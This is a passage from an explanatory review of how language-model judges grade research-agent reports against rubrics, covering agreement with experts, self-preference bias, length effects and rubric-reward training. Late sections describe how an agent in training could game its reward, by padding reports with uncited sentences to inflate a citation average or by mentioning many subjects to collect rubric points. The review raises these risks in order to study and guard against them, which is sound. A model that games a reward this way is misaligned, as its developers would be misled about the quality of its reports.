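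The same 100 verdicts give 86%, 0.51 or 72.5%, and the macro F1 used in earlier sections would be 0.75. The gap between agreement and kappa can be even wider on real criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch tested a model judge on chemistry exam answers. On one criterion, the judge agreed with the human grader on 93% of 29 answers, yet kappa was 0. Nearly all the students had met the criterion, so a judge could get the same result by marking it as met for every answer.

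### A large test on research reports

Peng and colleagues built *RuVerBench* to measure how well model judges apply single criteria. It has 1,615 criteria for research reports and 843 for records of coding agents at work. For research reports, the judge gets a question, a report and one criterion, and labels the criterion as met or unmet. The reports average about 7,100 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. According to the final human labels, the reports met 631 of the research criteria and failed the other 984.

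Two groups of people labelled the whole set without seeing each other's labels or any model's verdicts. They agreed on 90.4% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.808. Both figures include the coding half. Peng and colleagues then rechecked every disagreement before fixing the final label. The labelling took about 500 hours.

The table gives the balanced accuracy of five judges on the research criteria. The last row averages 17 of the 18 judges tested, leaving out an old, small model that did little better than guessing.

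| Judge | Logic | Facts | Numbers | Format | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95.7 | 93.8 | 93.8 | 95.6 | 94.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 | 90.4 | 94.6 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2 | 90.3 | 91.9 | 93.6 | 91.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4 | 91.0 | 93.3 | 95.1 | 91.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 82.1 | 82.3 | 85.9 | 91.9 | 85.6 |
| Average of 17 judges | 87.8 | 88.8 | 90.4 | 93.8 | 90.2 |

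The two human groups scored 95.4 and 93.6 against the final labels, averaging 94.5, so the best judge did as well as people. The comparison slightly favors people because any label both groups gave became the final one. If both groups made the same mistake, it would count as correct for them, and a judge that gave the right label would be marked wrong.

Most judges did worse on logic and facts than on format. A grader can quickly see whether a report contains a table, but must read much more closely to decide whether it explains why one thing caused another. Gemini was an exception, scoring almost the same on logic as on format.

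Peng and colleagues found two main kinds of error. Sometimes a judge accepted only part of what a criterion required. For example, one criterion required a table row to include a study's title, a statistical test and a finding about industry diversification. The judge passed a row that gave the market, the period and the main conclusion instead. At other times a judge added its own requirement. One report described a filter that stops a coding assistant from copying public code, but Claude Opus 4.7 failed it because the report didn't call the filter a necessary safeguard.

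Judges also differ in strictness. On research reports, GPT-5.4 and Gemini tended to accept answers that almost met a criterion, while Claude was stricter about facts and formatting. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three judges with experts and found all three too strict. When the experts considered a criterion unmet, the judges nearly always agreed, but they agreed less often when the experts considered it met.

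*RuVerBench* tests judges under good conditions, because Peng and colleagues had already removed the unclear criteria. Their human labellers were trained annotators rather than specialists in each subject, and they followed guidelines similar to the judges' instructions. Under both, graders had to accept a paraphrase and reject partial coverage. The results therefore show that good judges can apply clear criteria under shared rules. They are weaker evidence of how judges would apply a criterion such as "gives accurate and up-to-date costs for the new lines", on which people would also disagree.

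This may help explain why Sharma and colleagues found a macro F1 of at most 0.76 on their own criteria, some of which are in *RuVerBench*. Their judge models were also older. Both figures are for verdicts of met or not met. Counting "partly met" as a separate verdict lowers agreement.

### Prompts, batches and votes

Peng and colleagues tested whether changing a judge's instructions improves its grading, using six judges on a fifth of the benchmark. A strict prompt told the judge to accept only explicit and complete coverage, and a flexible prompt told it to accept equivalent wording. On research reports, the strict prompt lowered balanced accuracy for four of the six judges, by up to 4.0 points. The flexible prompt's effect ranged from −2.5 to +2.4 points. The test included only about 320 research criteria, so a change of one or two points comes from a few verdicts.

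Peng and colleagues' results suggest that any change to a prompt needs a fresh check against human labels, for strong judges as well as weak ones. They conclude that weaker judges are more sensitive to the prompt, based mainly on the coding half, where the strict version raised the two weakest judges by 8.5 and 11.8 points. But the strict version also lowered the strongest of the six judges, Kimi K2.6, by 9.2 points in that half, and it affected Kimi more than any other judge on research reports.

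Grading several criteria in one request is cheaper because the judge reads the report only once. With two to four criteria per request, accuracy on research reports changed by −6.5 to +2.3 points, and larger batches weren't consistently worse. On the much longer coding records, every judge lost accuracy with four or five criteria per request, often by more than ten points.

Much larger batches can still give fairly stable verdicts. In *FinResearchBench II*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) put all of the roughly one hundred criteria for a financial report into a single request and ran it three times. About 9% of the verdicts changed at least once. Verdicts on insight changed more often (10.0%) than verdicts on following instructions (6.9%). This measures only consistency, since a judge can make the same mistake three times.

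Another option is to ask the same judge several times and take the majority verdict. On research reports this raised balanced accuracy by at most 1.2 points, and most of the gain came within five votes. Voting helps only when the judge is usually right. If the judge has an 80% chance of judging a criterion correctly, the majority of three votes is correct 90% of the time. If its chance is 40%, perhaps because it misreads the criterion, the majority is correct only 35% of the time.

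Votes from different models could correct more mistakes. The errors of Gemini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 on research reports overlapped by only 16% on average, so when one is wrong, the other two may well be right. But the judges on a panel have to be good. Rao and Callison-Burch combined three judges to mark chatbot conversations, and the panel matched the reference labels 57.1% of the time, compared with 60.4% for its best member alone and 19.4% for its worst.

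### Experienced professionals disagree too

Luan and colleagues compared three model judges with three financial analysts who each had about ten years' experience. All six gave verdicts on the same 4,052 pairs of a report and a criterion. Language models had written the criteria. The results can be summarised in four ways:

| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| One analyst with another | 81.1% | 0.62 |
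| One model with one analyst | 84.8% | 0.69 |
| Majority of models with majority of analysts | 90.4% | 0.81 |
| Same, counting only verdicts on which each panel was unanimous | 98.7% | 0.97 |

A model agreed with an analyst slightly more often than two analysts agreed with each other, so there was often no single expert verdict on these criteria for a judge to match. Some of the criteria were probably too vague, since Luan and colleagues had not yet filtered them. The analysts may also have made mistakes while checking long reports line by line.

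The 98.7% figure in the paper's abstract leaves out the hard verdicts, the 29% on which at least one panel was split. The 84.8% figure is a better guide to how often a single judge will agree with a single expert.

When the three models disagreed, the analysts also disagreed 60% of the time, compared with 17% when the models were unanimous. An evaluator with a small budget for experts could therefore send them only the criteria on which the models disagree.

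*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical studies, found a similar range. Across ten studies that reported kappa between model judges and experts, kappa ran from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78.

### How the check is run

The highest figure for a research benchmark is the 99% already mentioned for the judge in *Mind2Web 2*. It comes from a human check of 15 tasks with two answers each, excluding answers that had failed completely. One evaluator, who had not worked on the judge but knew the tasks well, gave 720 verdicts. Of these, 35 differed from the judge's, so raw agreement was 95.1%.

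A developer of the judge then went through the 35 disagreements with the evaluator. They decided the evaluator had been wrong in 27. One of the other eight was the case of conflicting sources described earlier, which left seven errors by the judge, or 1% of the 720.

Reviewing disagreements is sensible because people make mistakes, but here the reviewer had a stake in the result. Also, nobody reviewed the 685 verdicts on which the evaluator and the judge agreed. Almost none of those would be wrong if the two made unrelated errors, but more would be if both tended to miss the same things, such as a qualification buried in a long page. The judge's accuracy on these answers is probably between 95% and 99%. Its task was also narrower than most, since many verdicts only required comparing one claim with one cited page.

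Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave people an easier task when they checked the model judge used in *A Tale of Two Graphs*, their paper on the research agent DualGraph. They showed five people the judge's scores on 254 criteria, along with its reasons, and asked whether each score was reasonable. The answer was yes in 97.5% of 1,270 responses.

Experts may approve a score that they would not have given themselves. If a judge gives a report 7 out of 10 for depth and explains why, an expert who would have given it 5 may still call the 7 reasonable. The explanation may also persuade the expert before they have formed their own view. *FinReasoning* (2026), a benchmark for financial research, checked its judge in much the same way, by having two experts mark each verdict they saw as valid or invalid.

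The five people also agreed little about the judge's mistakes. All five approved 225 of the 254 criteria, and the other 29 drew 32 objections in total, so at most three criteria drew objections from more than one person. Shi and colleagues report high agreement among the five (0.95 on Gwet's AC1), but this mostly reflects that nearly every response was a yes. A version of kappa for several graders, calculated from the same counts, would be below 0.1.

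### When two judges mark the same reports

Rao and Callison-Burch compared two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with each other, without a human reference. Both judges marked reports by three research agents on the benchmark of Xu and colleagues. They agreed on 78.5% of 2,793 pairs of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53.

If each criterion has a right answer, exactly one judge is wrong whenever they disagree, so their error rates must add up to at least 21.5%, an average of at least 10.75% each. That is higher than the stronger judges' error rates on *RuVerBench*. However, these criteria had not gone through the same filter as those in *RuVerBench*, and many concern open problems in AI research.

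Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the criteria by keywords to see where the judges disagreed:

| Kind of criterion | Pairs of verdicts | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | 30 | 36.7% |
| Critical analysis | 513 | 27.9% |
| Explanation | 2,061 | 21.1% |
| Comparison | 597 | 19.8% |
| Depth | 84 | 14.3% |

Among the larger groups of criteria, critical analysis had the worst results. It is harder to judge whether a report properly weighs a method's limitations than whether it compares two methods. Results for the quantitative criteria look worse still, but they come from only 30 pairs. A criterion could belong to more than one group.

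In 75% of the disagreements, Gemini gave "met" and Claude gave "not met". As a result, Gemini's average scores were higher for every agent, by 15 points for OpenAI's, 12 for Google's and 4 for xAI's. Because the gap varied by agent, subtracting a fixed amount from a lenient judge's scores would not make them match a strict judge's.

### Do judges favour their own family?

A judge might also be lenient towards reports by its own model or by others from the same company. *FinProBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested for this on financial work. Judges from four model families (GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini) marked 20 tasks, each completed by a human professional and three AI agents. The judges agreed with one another fairly well, at 89.5% and a kappa of 0.76. The researchers then rescored each agent's work without the judge from the same company and found no material bias. Differences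 in the judges' general strictness were about ten times as large as any effect of a shared model family.

This test could easily miss a moderate bias. If one of four judges inflated its own family's score by 4 points, the panel's average would rise by only 1 point, which is less than the uncertainty of around 5 points in each average. The result is therefore stronger evidence that such a panel limits the effect of a judge's bias than that its members are impartial.

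Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found a bias toward the judge's own work, even on criteria that leave no room for taste. They used instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas", and tests of whether code works. Because the correct verdicts were known, they could measure how often a judge passed work that had failed. They divided that rate for the judge's own work by the rate for work from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no bias.

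On the code tests, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% correct overall, so it rarely passed other models' failed work, and even a modest rate of passing its own would produce a large ratio. Favoritism may not be the cause, since a model that misunderstood a problem when it wrote the code is likely to misunderstand it again when it marks the code. The effect on the score is the same in both cases. On the simple instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

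Pombal and colleagues also tested the judges on HealthBench, which is closer to a research rubric because many of its criteria need interpretation. There was no answer key, so they compared each judge with the majority of a five-model panel. Self-preference moved scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4. Criteria that describe faults were more vulnerable to self-preference than those that describe merits, which matters for research rubrics with penalties. Some judges showed the opposite bias. Llama 4 Maverick was less likely to pass its own failures than those of unrelated models, with a ratio of 0.71.

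The size of the bias varies just as much in *K-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on requests from scientists. GPT-5.6 Sol scored its own runs 0.83 points higher than expected from each judge's general strictness and the other judges' scores for those runs. That is about twice the gap between the top two models on the leaderboard. Grok 4.5 scored its own runs only 0.11 points higher than expected.

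Hiding the models' names doesn't stop judges from favouring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and revealing the names made the bias slightly smaller. Judges may recognise their own style, or they may prefer text that resembles what they would write. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) supports the second explanation. When judges compared pairs of answers, they favoured those from their own model families, but this effect shrank by 61% once the analysis accounted for the probability each judge assigned to the text.

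The simplest precaution against judges favoring their own model family is to use judges from companies whose agents aren't in the comparison. When that isn't possible, evaluators can use a panel of judges and also publish the scores with same-family verdicts removed. This bias doesn't always change which model ranks first. In *Re-Search* (2026), a study of how well models guess research ideas by asking questions, each judge rated its own family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other judges did, but all of them ranked GPT-5.4 first.

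### From wrong verdicts to wrong scores

Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict 8% of the time, whether or not the criterion is really met. That is close to Kimi K2.6, the second-best judge on *RuVerBench*. If a report truly meets a share *p* of equally weighted criteria, the judge will tick 92% of those and 8% of the rest, so on average:

judged score = 0.92p + 0.08(1 − p) = 0.08 + 0.84p

The tram report, with a true score of 0.60, would average 0.584, and a report that deserved 0.70 would average 0.668. The gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.084 because every difference is multiplied by 0.84.

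More generally, let *a* be the share of unmet criteria that the judge passes and *b* the share of met criteria that it fails. The multiplier is 1 − a − b, or twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. It is about 0.89 for the best judge on *RuVerBench* and 0.71 for GPT-OSS-20B.

Two judges with the same balanced accuracy can err in opposite directions, one scoring too high and the other too low. A lenient judge that passes 12% of unmet criteria and fails 4% of met ones has a balanced accuracy of 92%, as does a strict judge that passes 4% of unmet criteria and fails 12% of met ones. On average, the lenient judge would give the tram report 0.62 and the strict one would give it 0.54.

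The same arithmetic applies to self-preference. If a judge normally passes 8% of unmet criteria but passes 12% in reports from its own model family, a report from that family with a true score of 0.60 gains 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points. Adding more tasks doesn't remove this advantage.

Random errors average out over many tasks, but they matter on a single report. With an error rate of 8%, each verdict has a variance of 0.08 × 0.92, or 0.074. Over 25 equally weighted criteria, the standard deviation of the score is √(0.074 ÷ 25), or about 5 points, so two equally good reports could easily score 7 points apart. Over 100 tasks, the noise in an agent's average falls to about half a point. These figures assume that errors are independent. The noise is larger if errors occur together, as they may when a judge overlooks the paragraph on line C and gets the name, length and cost wrong.

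Gates make a judge's errors matter more, because a node scores zero if the judge marks any critical criterion as failed. If a node has five critical criteria and the judge gets each verdict right 92% of the time, independently of the others, a report that meets all five has a 0.92⁵, or 66%, chance of passing. It therefore wrongly scores zero on that node about a third of the time. The reverse mistake is much rarer, since a report that fails one of the five passes only when the judge misses that failure and gets the other four right, which happens 6% of the time.

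Gated scores therefore come out too low for good reports. The table uses the gated tram tree from earlier, with three critical facts for each line and a non-critical conclusion:

| Report | Plain count, true | Plain count, judged | Gated, true | Gated, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything right | 1 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.81 |
| The agent's report | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

An evaluator could have a second judge review every gate the first judge fails, and count the gate as met if the second judge passes it. If the judges' errors are independent, a node with five met gates would then pass 97% of the time instead of 66%. But a node with one of the five unmet would pass 15% of the time instead of 6%, so a second review suits tasks where rejecting a good item is worse than accepting a bad one.

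## Does a higher score mean a better report?

Suppose a reader wants to know which of the three tram lines their city should copy. One report gives the full table and correctly names line C as the cheapest per kilometre, so it meets all ten criteria of the plain rubric. A second report leaves out the length of line A and scores 9, but it explains that line C was cheap because it reused an old railway, which the reader's city doesn't have. Most experts would probably prefer the second report, yet it gets the lower score even if the judge gets all 20 verdicts right.

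To find this problem, researchers have to ask experts to judge whole reports and compare their judgments with the scores, because checking verdicts one at a time can't reveal it.

### Comparing scores with experts' ratings

Huang and colleagues made this comparison for 72 reports, six on each of 12 questions. For each question, three of ten raters with PhD-level training rated all six reports from 1 to 10 for breadth, depth and overall quality, without knowing which agent wrote a report or how it had scored.

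The table shows how closely three ways of adding up the same verdicts matched the experts' ranking by overall quality. Both measures equal 1 when two rankings are identical.

| Way of adding up | Rank correlation | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth and depth, combined | 0.833 | 0.751 |
| Average of the coverage at each level of the tree | 0.718 | 0.615 |
| Plain count | 0.597 | 0.508 |

Kendall's τ is easier to interpret because it comes from counting pairs. Six reports make 15 pairs, and a τ of 0.751 means that the score ordered roughly two pairs differently from the experts. A plain count ordered nearly four differently.

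The verdicts were the same throughout, so only the way they were added up can explain the difference. This seems to conflict with *From Structure to Validity*, which found no consistent gain from changing the weights. But most of the criteria in *DRBench Pro* concern remote details, which therefore dominate a plain count. A rubric of 25 hand-written criteria probably needs less correction.

The ratings also support the formula's reduced credit for facts that come after a gap in a chain. Depth scores calculated this way correlated with the experts' depth ratings at 0.813. Giving those facts full credit lowered the correlation to 0.761, and giving them none lowered it to 0.755.

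With only six reports per question, one misplaced report can change the correlation a lot. If a score ranked the reports exactly as the experts did, except that it put their favourite last, the correlation would fall from 1 to 0.14. Averaging over 12 questions reduces the effect of such errors, but some of the gap between 0.833 and 0.718 could still be due to chance. On the other hand, the six agents were hard to tell apart, with average scores between 44.8% and 47.8% on the full benchmark. Matching the experts would have been easier on a mix of excellent and terrible reports.

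*FinProBench* offers a less direct check. Human professionals also completed its financial tasks, and their documents should score well if the rubrics measure professional quality. On average, the model judges gave the professionals 73.7 out of 100 and the three AI agents 70.3, 70.2 and 69.6, with overlapping margins of error. The agents may have been nearly as good as the professionals. But the general criteria were based on features found in at least 60% of real documents by people in the same job, such as a section on risks. An agent can copy such features without the judgement behind them, which could also explain the close scores. Blind expert ratings of the same documents would help to show which explanation is right.

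### How far do experts agree with one another?

No score can match experts' ratings perfectly if other experts would rate the same reports differently. These differences can be small when experts judge a single criterion. For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), scientists, financiers and consultants wrote rubrics for reports in their own fields. When two more people with the same expertise repeated 1,127 of the verdicts, agreement among the three was very high (kappa = 0.912). Huang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.841 between two people who chose among three verdicts.

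It is harder to agree on which report is better than on which rubric items each report meets. Two experts can mark the same rubric items as met for the two tram reports and still disagree about whether the missing length matters more than the missing explanation.

Huang and colleagues averaged the three ratings of each report and give no figure for how closely the raters agreed. But the correlation of 0.833 puts a rough lower limit on it. Suppose that each rating combines an opinion that the experts share with personal variation that is independent from one expert to the next. If the ratings of any two experts have a correlation of *r*, the highest correlation that a score could have with the average of three is:

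ceiling = √(3r ÷ (1 + 2r))

| Correlation between two experts | Ceiling for any score |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 |

The combined score's 0.833 implies a correlation of at least about 0.43 between experts. The formula is only approximate for rank correlations, and the small sample makes the true limit uncertain. If the experts' correlation was 0.6, the combined score came close to the best possible result. The plain count, at 0.597, fell well short of the limit whether the experts' correlation was 0.43 or 0.6.

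Two people can rate the same report differently without either being wrong. A transport planner and a journalist could want different things from a report on trams, and the report with the highest average rating might suit neither of them.

### Passing the checks and failing the client

Asthana and colleagues had former management consultants mark 210 responses against a list of about 15 pass-or-fail checks per task. The consultants also gave each response a mark from 0 to 3 for each of five qualities, including data accuracy, analysis and format. A response counted as acceptable if it passed at least 80% of the checks, averaged at least 2.5 on the five qualities and had no zeros.

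The two sets of marks had a correlation of 0.80, so responses that passed more checks usually got higher marks from the consultants. Yet of the 59 responses that passed at least 80% of the checks, only 29 were acceptable. Of the other 30, 13 had no mark below 2 but too low an average, and 17 had at least one mark below 2. Twelve of those 17 fell below 2 on only one quality, which was the execution of the calculations and other operations in five, the data in four and the format in three.

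The correlation of 0.80 is probably too high. The same consultant seems to have entered both sets of marks, and a second reviewed them with instructions to question any response whose checks and quality marks didn't fit together, such as a high pass rate on the numerical checks with a low mark for execution. The second consultant didn't mark the response from scratch, so the study can't show how often two consultants would disagree. Asthana and colleagues plan to measure that separately.

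In one of their tasks, a single wrong number can reverse the recommendation. A company has to decide whether to sign a shipping contract for $9.9 million or pay market rates, which come to $4.95 million plus the price of 8,100 tons of fuel. One of the files contains a placeholder fuel price of $400 a ton, which the agent is supposed to replace with the current price. An agent that uses the placeholder gets a market cost of $8.19 million and wrongly recommends paying market rates. It still gets the shipping volume, the contract cost and the base market cost right, three of the six things the company asked for.

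The answer key for this task also depends on an uncertain fuel price. It lists the contract as the right choice, on the assumption that fuel costs more than $612 a ton, but the same notes give a price of around $600 to $650. At $600, the market option costs $9.81 million and is cheaper than the contract. If the grader followed the key, an agent that found this price and correctly chose the market option would fail the decision check.

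### What the criteria leave out

Huang and colleagues publish one full report, by OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, on the origins of "roguelike" computer games. It met 10 of the 12 criteria they selected as examples. One of the two it failed was about using fixed starting numbers to generate very large game worlds, which they call an optional extension. Few readers would miss it. Readers might care more that all 31 references point to the same three web articles. The benchmark measures coverage, so the narrow sourcing doesn't affect the score.

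Citations can be wrong as well as narrow. *ClaimProbe* found omitted evidence and misattributed claims while rubric scores stayed stable. In the study by Asthana and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 cited a Chinese datasheet for an electronic component and two programming questions from the website Stack Overflow in an analysis of how to reassign delivery riders in India. All three pages exist, so a check for broken links would pass them. To catch the problem, a grader has to open each page or at least compare its address with a list of permitted sources.

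Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, measured how often rubrics miss false statements. They took 750 reports and made a second version of each, changing three to five facts to plausible errors, such as a wrong date or a missing "not". A model judge then scored both versions with two kinds of generated rubric, one based on a collection of evidence on the topic and the other on the question and a search for it.

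| Rubric made from | Original preferred, counting ties as half | Pairs "undetected" |
|---|---|---|
| A collection of evidence | 93.9% | 46 |
| The question and a search | 86.8% | 99 |

The last column understates how often the rubrics missed the difference, because it counts each tie as only half a failure. If every failure was a tie, the evidence-based rubrics failed to score the original higher in 92 pairs, and the other rubrics in 198. Ties are expected because the evidence-based rubrics have only seven criteria on average, and an error that none of the criteria cover doesn't change the score. The test also probably favoured the evidence-based rubrics, because the agent that wrote the reports had trained on rubrics of the same kind and was therefore likely to include the facts they check.

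Rubrics can also give little weight to how well a report reads. In *ProfBench*, only 3% of the criteria concern style. A rubric that only checks separate facts would give a report much the same score if someone shuffled its paragraphs. Huang and colleagues checked whether 500 reports scattered related facts, and found that when a report met two linked criteria, the evidence for both was in the same section 87% of the time. However, a section can contain both facts without explaining how they are connected.

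### Do longer reports score higher?

On Sharma and colleagues' benchmark, longer reports scored somewhat higher, with correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28, so length accounted for only 6% to 8% of the variation in scores. The simplest explanation is that a longer report has room for more of the required facts. But a model judge may also grade long reports more leniently, for example by giving credit for the cost of line C just because the report discusses costs at length.

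The link between length and score looks stronger when whole agents are compared. Across the 16 agents in *DRBench Pro*, average length and average score have a rank correlation of 0.54. Among the seven models that used the same research procedure, the order by length matches the order by score, apart from a tie. But there are exceptions. Perplexity's research agent scored 46.1% with an average of 8,987 words, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45.5% with an average of 1,523.

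Huang and colleagues then asked the seven models to repeat 24 of the tasks with a target of 1,200 words:

| Model | Original words | Original score | Words with target | Score with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 2,252 | 49.1% | 1,198 | 43.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 1,899 | 45.1% | 1,350 | 41.9% |
| GLM 5.2 | 1,622 | 45.2% | 1,496 | 44.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1,448 | 43.2% | 1,225 | 38.2% |
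| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,308 | 36.9% | 1,239 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 878 | 35.8% | 1,163 | 33.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 643 | 32.1% | 1,035 | 34.0% |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from 17 points to 11, so differences in length may explain part of the original gap but probably not most of it. Writing more didn't reliably raise scores. Qwen3.7 Plus wrote a third more than before and scored lower.

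This experiment can't separate the two explanations, because a model that has to write less also leaves out facts. Omissions are clearly part of the cause. In another test on 24 tasks, the seven models' reports failed to fully cover 47% of the criteria that their research material had covered. Qwen3.8 Max, which wrote the longest reports, kept 66% of what it had found, while Qwen3.7 Plus kept 36%.

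A controlled test would vary length and content separately, starting from a single report:

| | 600 words | 1,200 words |
|---|---|---|
| **10 required facts** | Plain version | The same facts with padding |
| **20 required facts** | Condensed version | Plain version |

If the judge responds only to content, scores will differ between reports with different facts but not between reports that differ only in wordiness. A person would have to confirm that each version contains the intended facts. *RubricAtlas* ran half of this test by padding financial reports and found no detectable rise in scores. This suggests that content matters more than wordiness, at least for that judge and those rubrics.

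Longer reports take longer to read, even if they score higher only because they contain more information. At 240 words a minute, Perplexity's average report takes 37 minutes to read and Gemini's takes six, though their scores are nearly the same. A reader in a hurry would prefer Gemini's, but a rubric that rewards only coverage gives no credit for brevity.

### Training an agent on its scores

Imperfect scores matter more when developers use them to train agents, because training reinforces whatever raises the score. If score and quality are linearly related with a correlation of 0.833, a report that scores two standard deviations above average has an expected quality about 1.7 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.597, that falls to about 1.2. Training can weaken the relationship further, since an agent may learn to write kinds of reports that the experts never rated.

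Two agents built on the same small model, Qwen3-8B, were trained on report rubrics. DR Tulu's criteria changed during training in response to the agent's own attempts. Zhu and colleagues fixed DeepRubric-8B's criteria in advance. A language model collected documents on a topic and arranged them in a tree of increasingly specific questions. It then wrote both the research question and its criteria from that tree, so that the criteria covered only what the question required.

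The table gives the agents' average scores on three benchmarks of long answers. Each agent learned from worked examples of research before the rubric training, and DeepRubric-8B learned from 200 of them.

| Stage | DeepRubric-8B | DR Tulu |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search tools | 40.6 | 40.6 |
| After the worked examples | 60.8 | 59.9 |
| After training on rubrics | 68.3 | 68.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the worked examples. Training on rubrics added about eight points to each agent, though DeepRubric-8B needed far less computing time for that gain. The source of the criteria also affected scores. In a shorter training run, criteria from the evidence tree brought the average to 67.1, compared with 64.8 for criteria written from the question alone and 63.3 for those written after a search. This comparison favored the tree, because the questions also came from it.

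One of the three benchmarks, *DeepResearch Bench*, the predecessor of *DeepResearch Bench II*, marks four qualities separately. These are the scores before and after the training on rubrics:

| Quality | DeepRubric-8B | DR Tulu |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 33.8 → 41.7 | 36.3 → 41.7 |
| Depth | 36.0 → 41.8 | 35.3 → 41.8 |
| Following instructions | 43.5 → 48.4 | 45.5 → 48.2 |
| Readability | 40.1 → 42.5 | 39.5 → 41.3 |

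Both agents gained most on comprehensiveness and depth, as one would expect from training on lists of required content. They gained least on readability, though it didn't get worse.

None of the three benchmarks supplied questions or criteria for training DeepRubric-8B, and their judges are different models from the one that gave its rewards, so the agent can't simply have learned to match the biases of a single judge. But all the judges are language models, and a bias they share would raise the scores on every benchmark.

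*ProfBench* faults *DeepResearch Bench* for using criteria and reference reports generated by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and says that no expert verified the criteria. As evidence of bias, it notes that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 48.5 on all four qualities, out of an assumed maximum of 50. The concern about the criteria is reasonable, but the maximum can't be 50, because GPT-5 with search scored 50.7 overall in the results of Zhu and colleagues.

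Zhu and colleagues also had three human evaluators with research experience compare 30 pairs of reports by DeepRubric-8B and DR Tulu. The evaluators didn't know which model had written which report, and a majority vote decided each pair.

| | DeepRubric-8B better | Tie | DR Tulu better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| Citations | 11 | 12 | 7 |
| Overall | 12 | 10 | 8 |

If people had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 would occur about half the time. For facts and evidence, the chance of a split as uneven as the one observed is about 13%. The automatic scores also put the two agents almost level. But both agents had trained on rubrics, so the comparison can't show whether such training makes reports better for readers. A more useful test would compare DeepRubric-8B before and after its rubric training. If people saw little difference between the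 two versions, the gain of 7.5 points would look doubtful.

The reward formula itself may let a model raise its score without writing a better report. Half of DeepRubric-8B's reward comes from the rubric, and the rest from citations, format and the number of searches. Part of the citation reward is an average over all the statements in a report, and an uncited sentence that needs no citation gets full marks. Suppose a report has ten cited claims and the sources support only five, for an average of 0.5. Adding ten linking sentences that need no citation raises the average to 0.75 if each one counts as a statement, which raises the total reward by 0.03.

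### Making scores harder to exploit

The most common safeguard is to hide the criteria from the agent. Agents in *DRBench Pro* see only the question, so they can't address the criteria one by one. But an agent in training can still learn what usually earns points. Because each task has more than 300 criteria and no penalties, mentioning as many related subjects as possible would be a sensible strategy.

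Penalties make that strategy riskier. *FinProBench* deducts points for serious failures. Some of its criteria also earn credit only if the answer is consistent with the earlier results it depends on. For example, a conclusion must follow from the report's own figures. Some drafts of Zhu and colleagues' rubrics included penalties, but the model that revised the drafts removed them, so the rubric reward has no deduction for a false statement that no criterion covers.

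Somebody has to foresee a fault before a rubric can penalize it. A general penalty for irrelevant material covers more cases, but graders will disagree more often about when it applies.

Checking each claim against its cited page, as some benchmarks do, can catch errors that nobody foresaw. This check works better as a separate score than as part of a total. In the reward for DeepRubric-8B, the rubric has a weight of 0.5 and citations have a weight of 0.2, so a gain of 10 points on the rubric makes up for a loss of 25 points on citations. If a developer requires a minimum citation score instead, a higher rubric score can't make up for citations that fall below it.

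Evaluators still need to occasionally compare all these measures with the opinions of experts who judge whole reports without seeing the criteria. They need to repeat the comparison as agents change, because a correlation measured on last year's reports may not hold for an agent that has since trained on the score. They also need more than 30 pairs of reports. If people preferred one agent's reports 60% of the time, an evaluator would need about 200 pairs without ties to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference.

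Pairs of reports are most informative when experts prefer the one with the lower score, because their reasons can become new criteria. An expert who chose the second tram report would probably mention the old railway, and the rubric could then include criteria for explaining why line C was cheap and whether another city could do the same.

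## How sure is it that one agent beats another?

Gemini Deep Research scored 67.7% on Sharma and colleagues' benchmark, and OpenAI Deep Research scored 66.4%. Repeating the test would change both scores slightly and might put OpenAI's agent first. Whether the 1.3-point lead means anything depends on how much scores vary for reasons unrelated to the agents' quality.

### Tasks, runs and judges

Scores vary partly because of the choice of tasks. The benchmark could have contained 101 other questions that were just as good, and the selection can favour either agent by chance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, describes two models that answer the same 100 true-or-false questions and get 50 and 52 right. Even if each model always gives the same answers, a new set of 100 questions would typically change a score by about five, so a lead of two is weak evidence that one model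 is better.

The choice wouldn't matter to someone who cared only about those 100 questions. NIST, the US standards agency, therefore distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Executive Gov describes benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as an estimate for a broader population of similar ones. People choosing an agent usually need the generalized figure, because they will ask their own questions.

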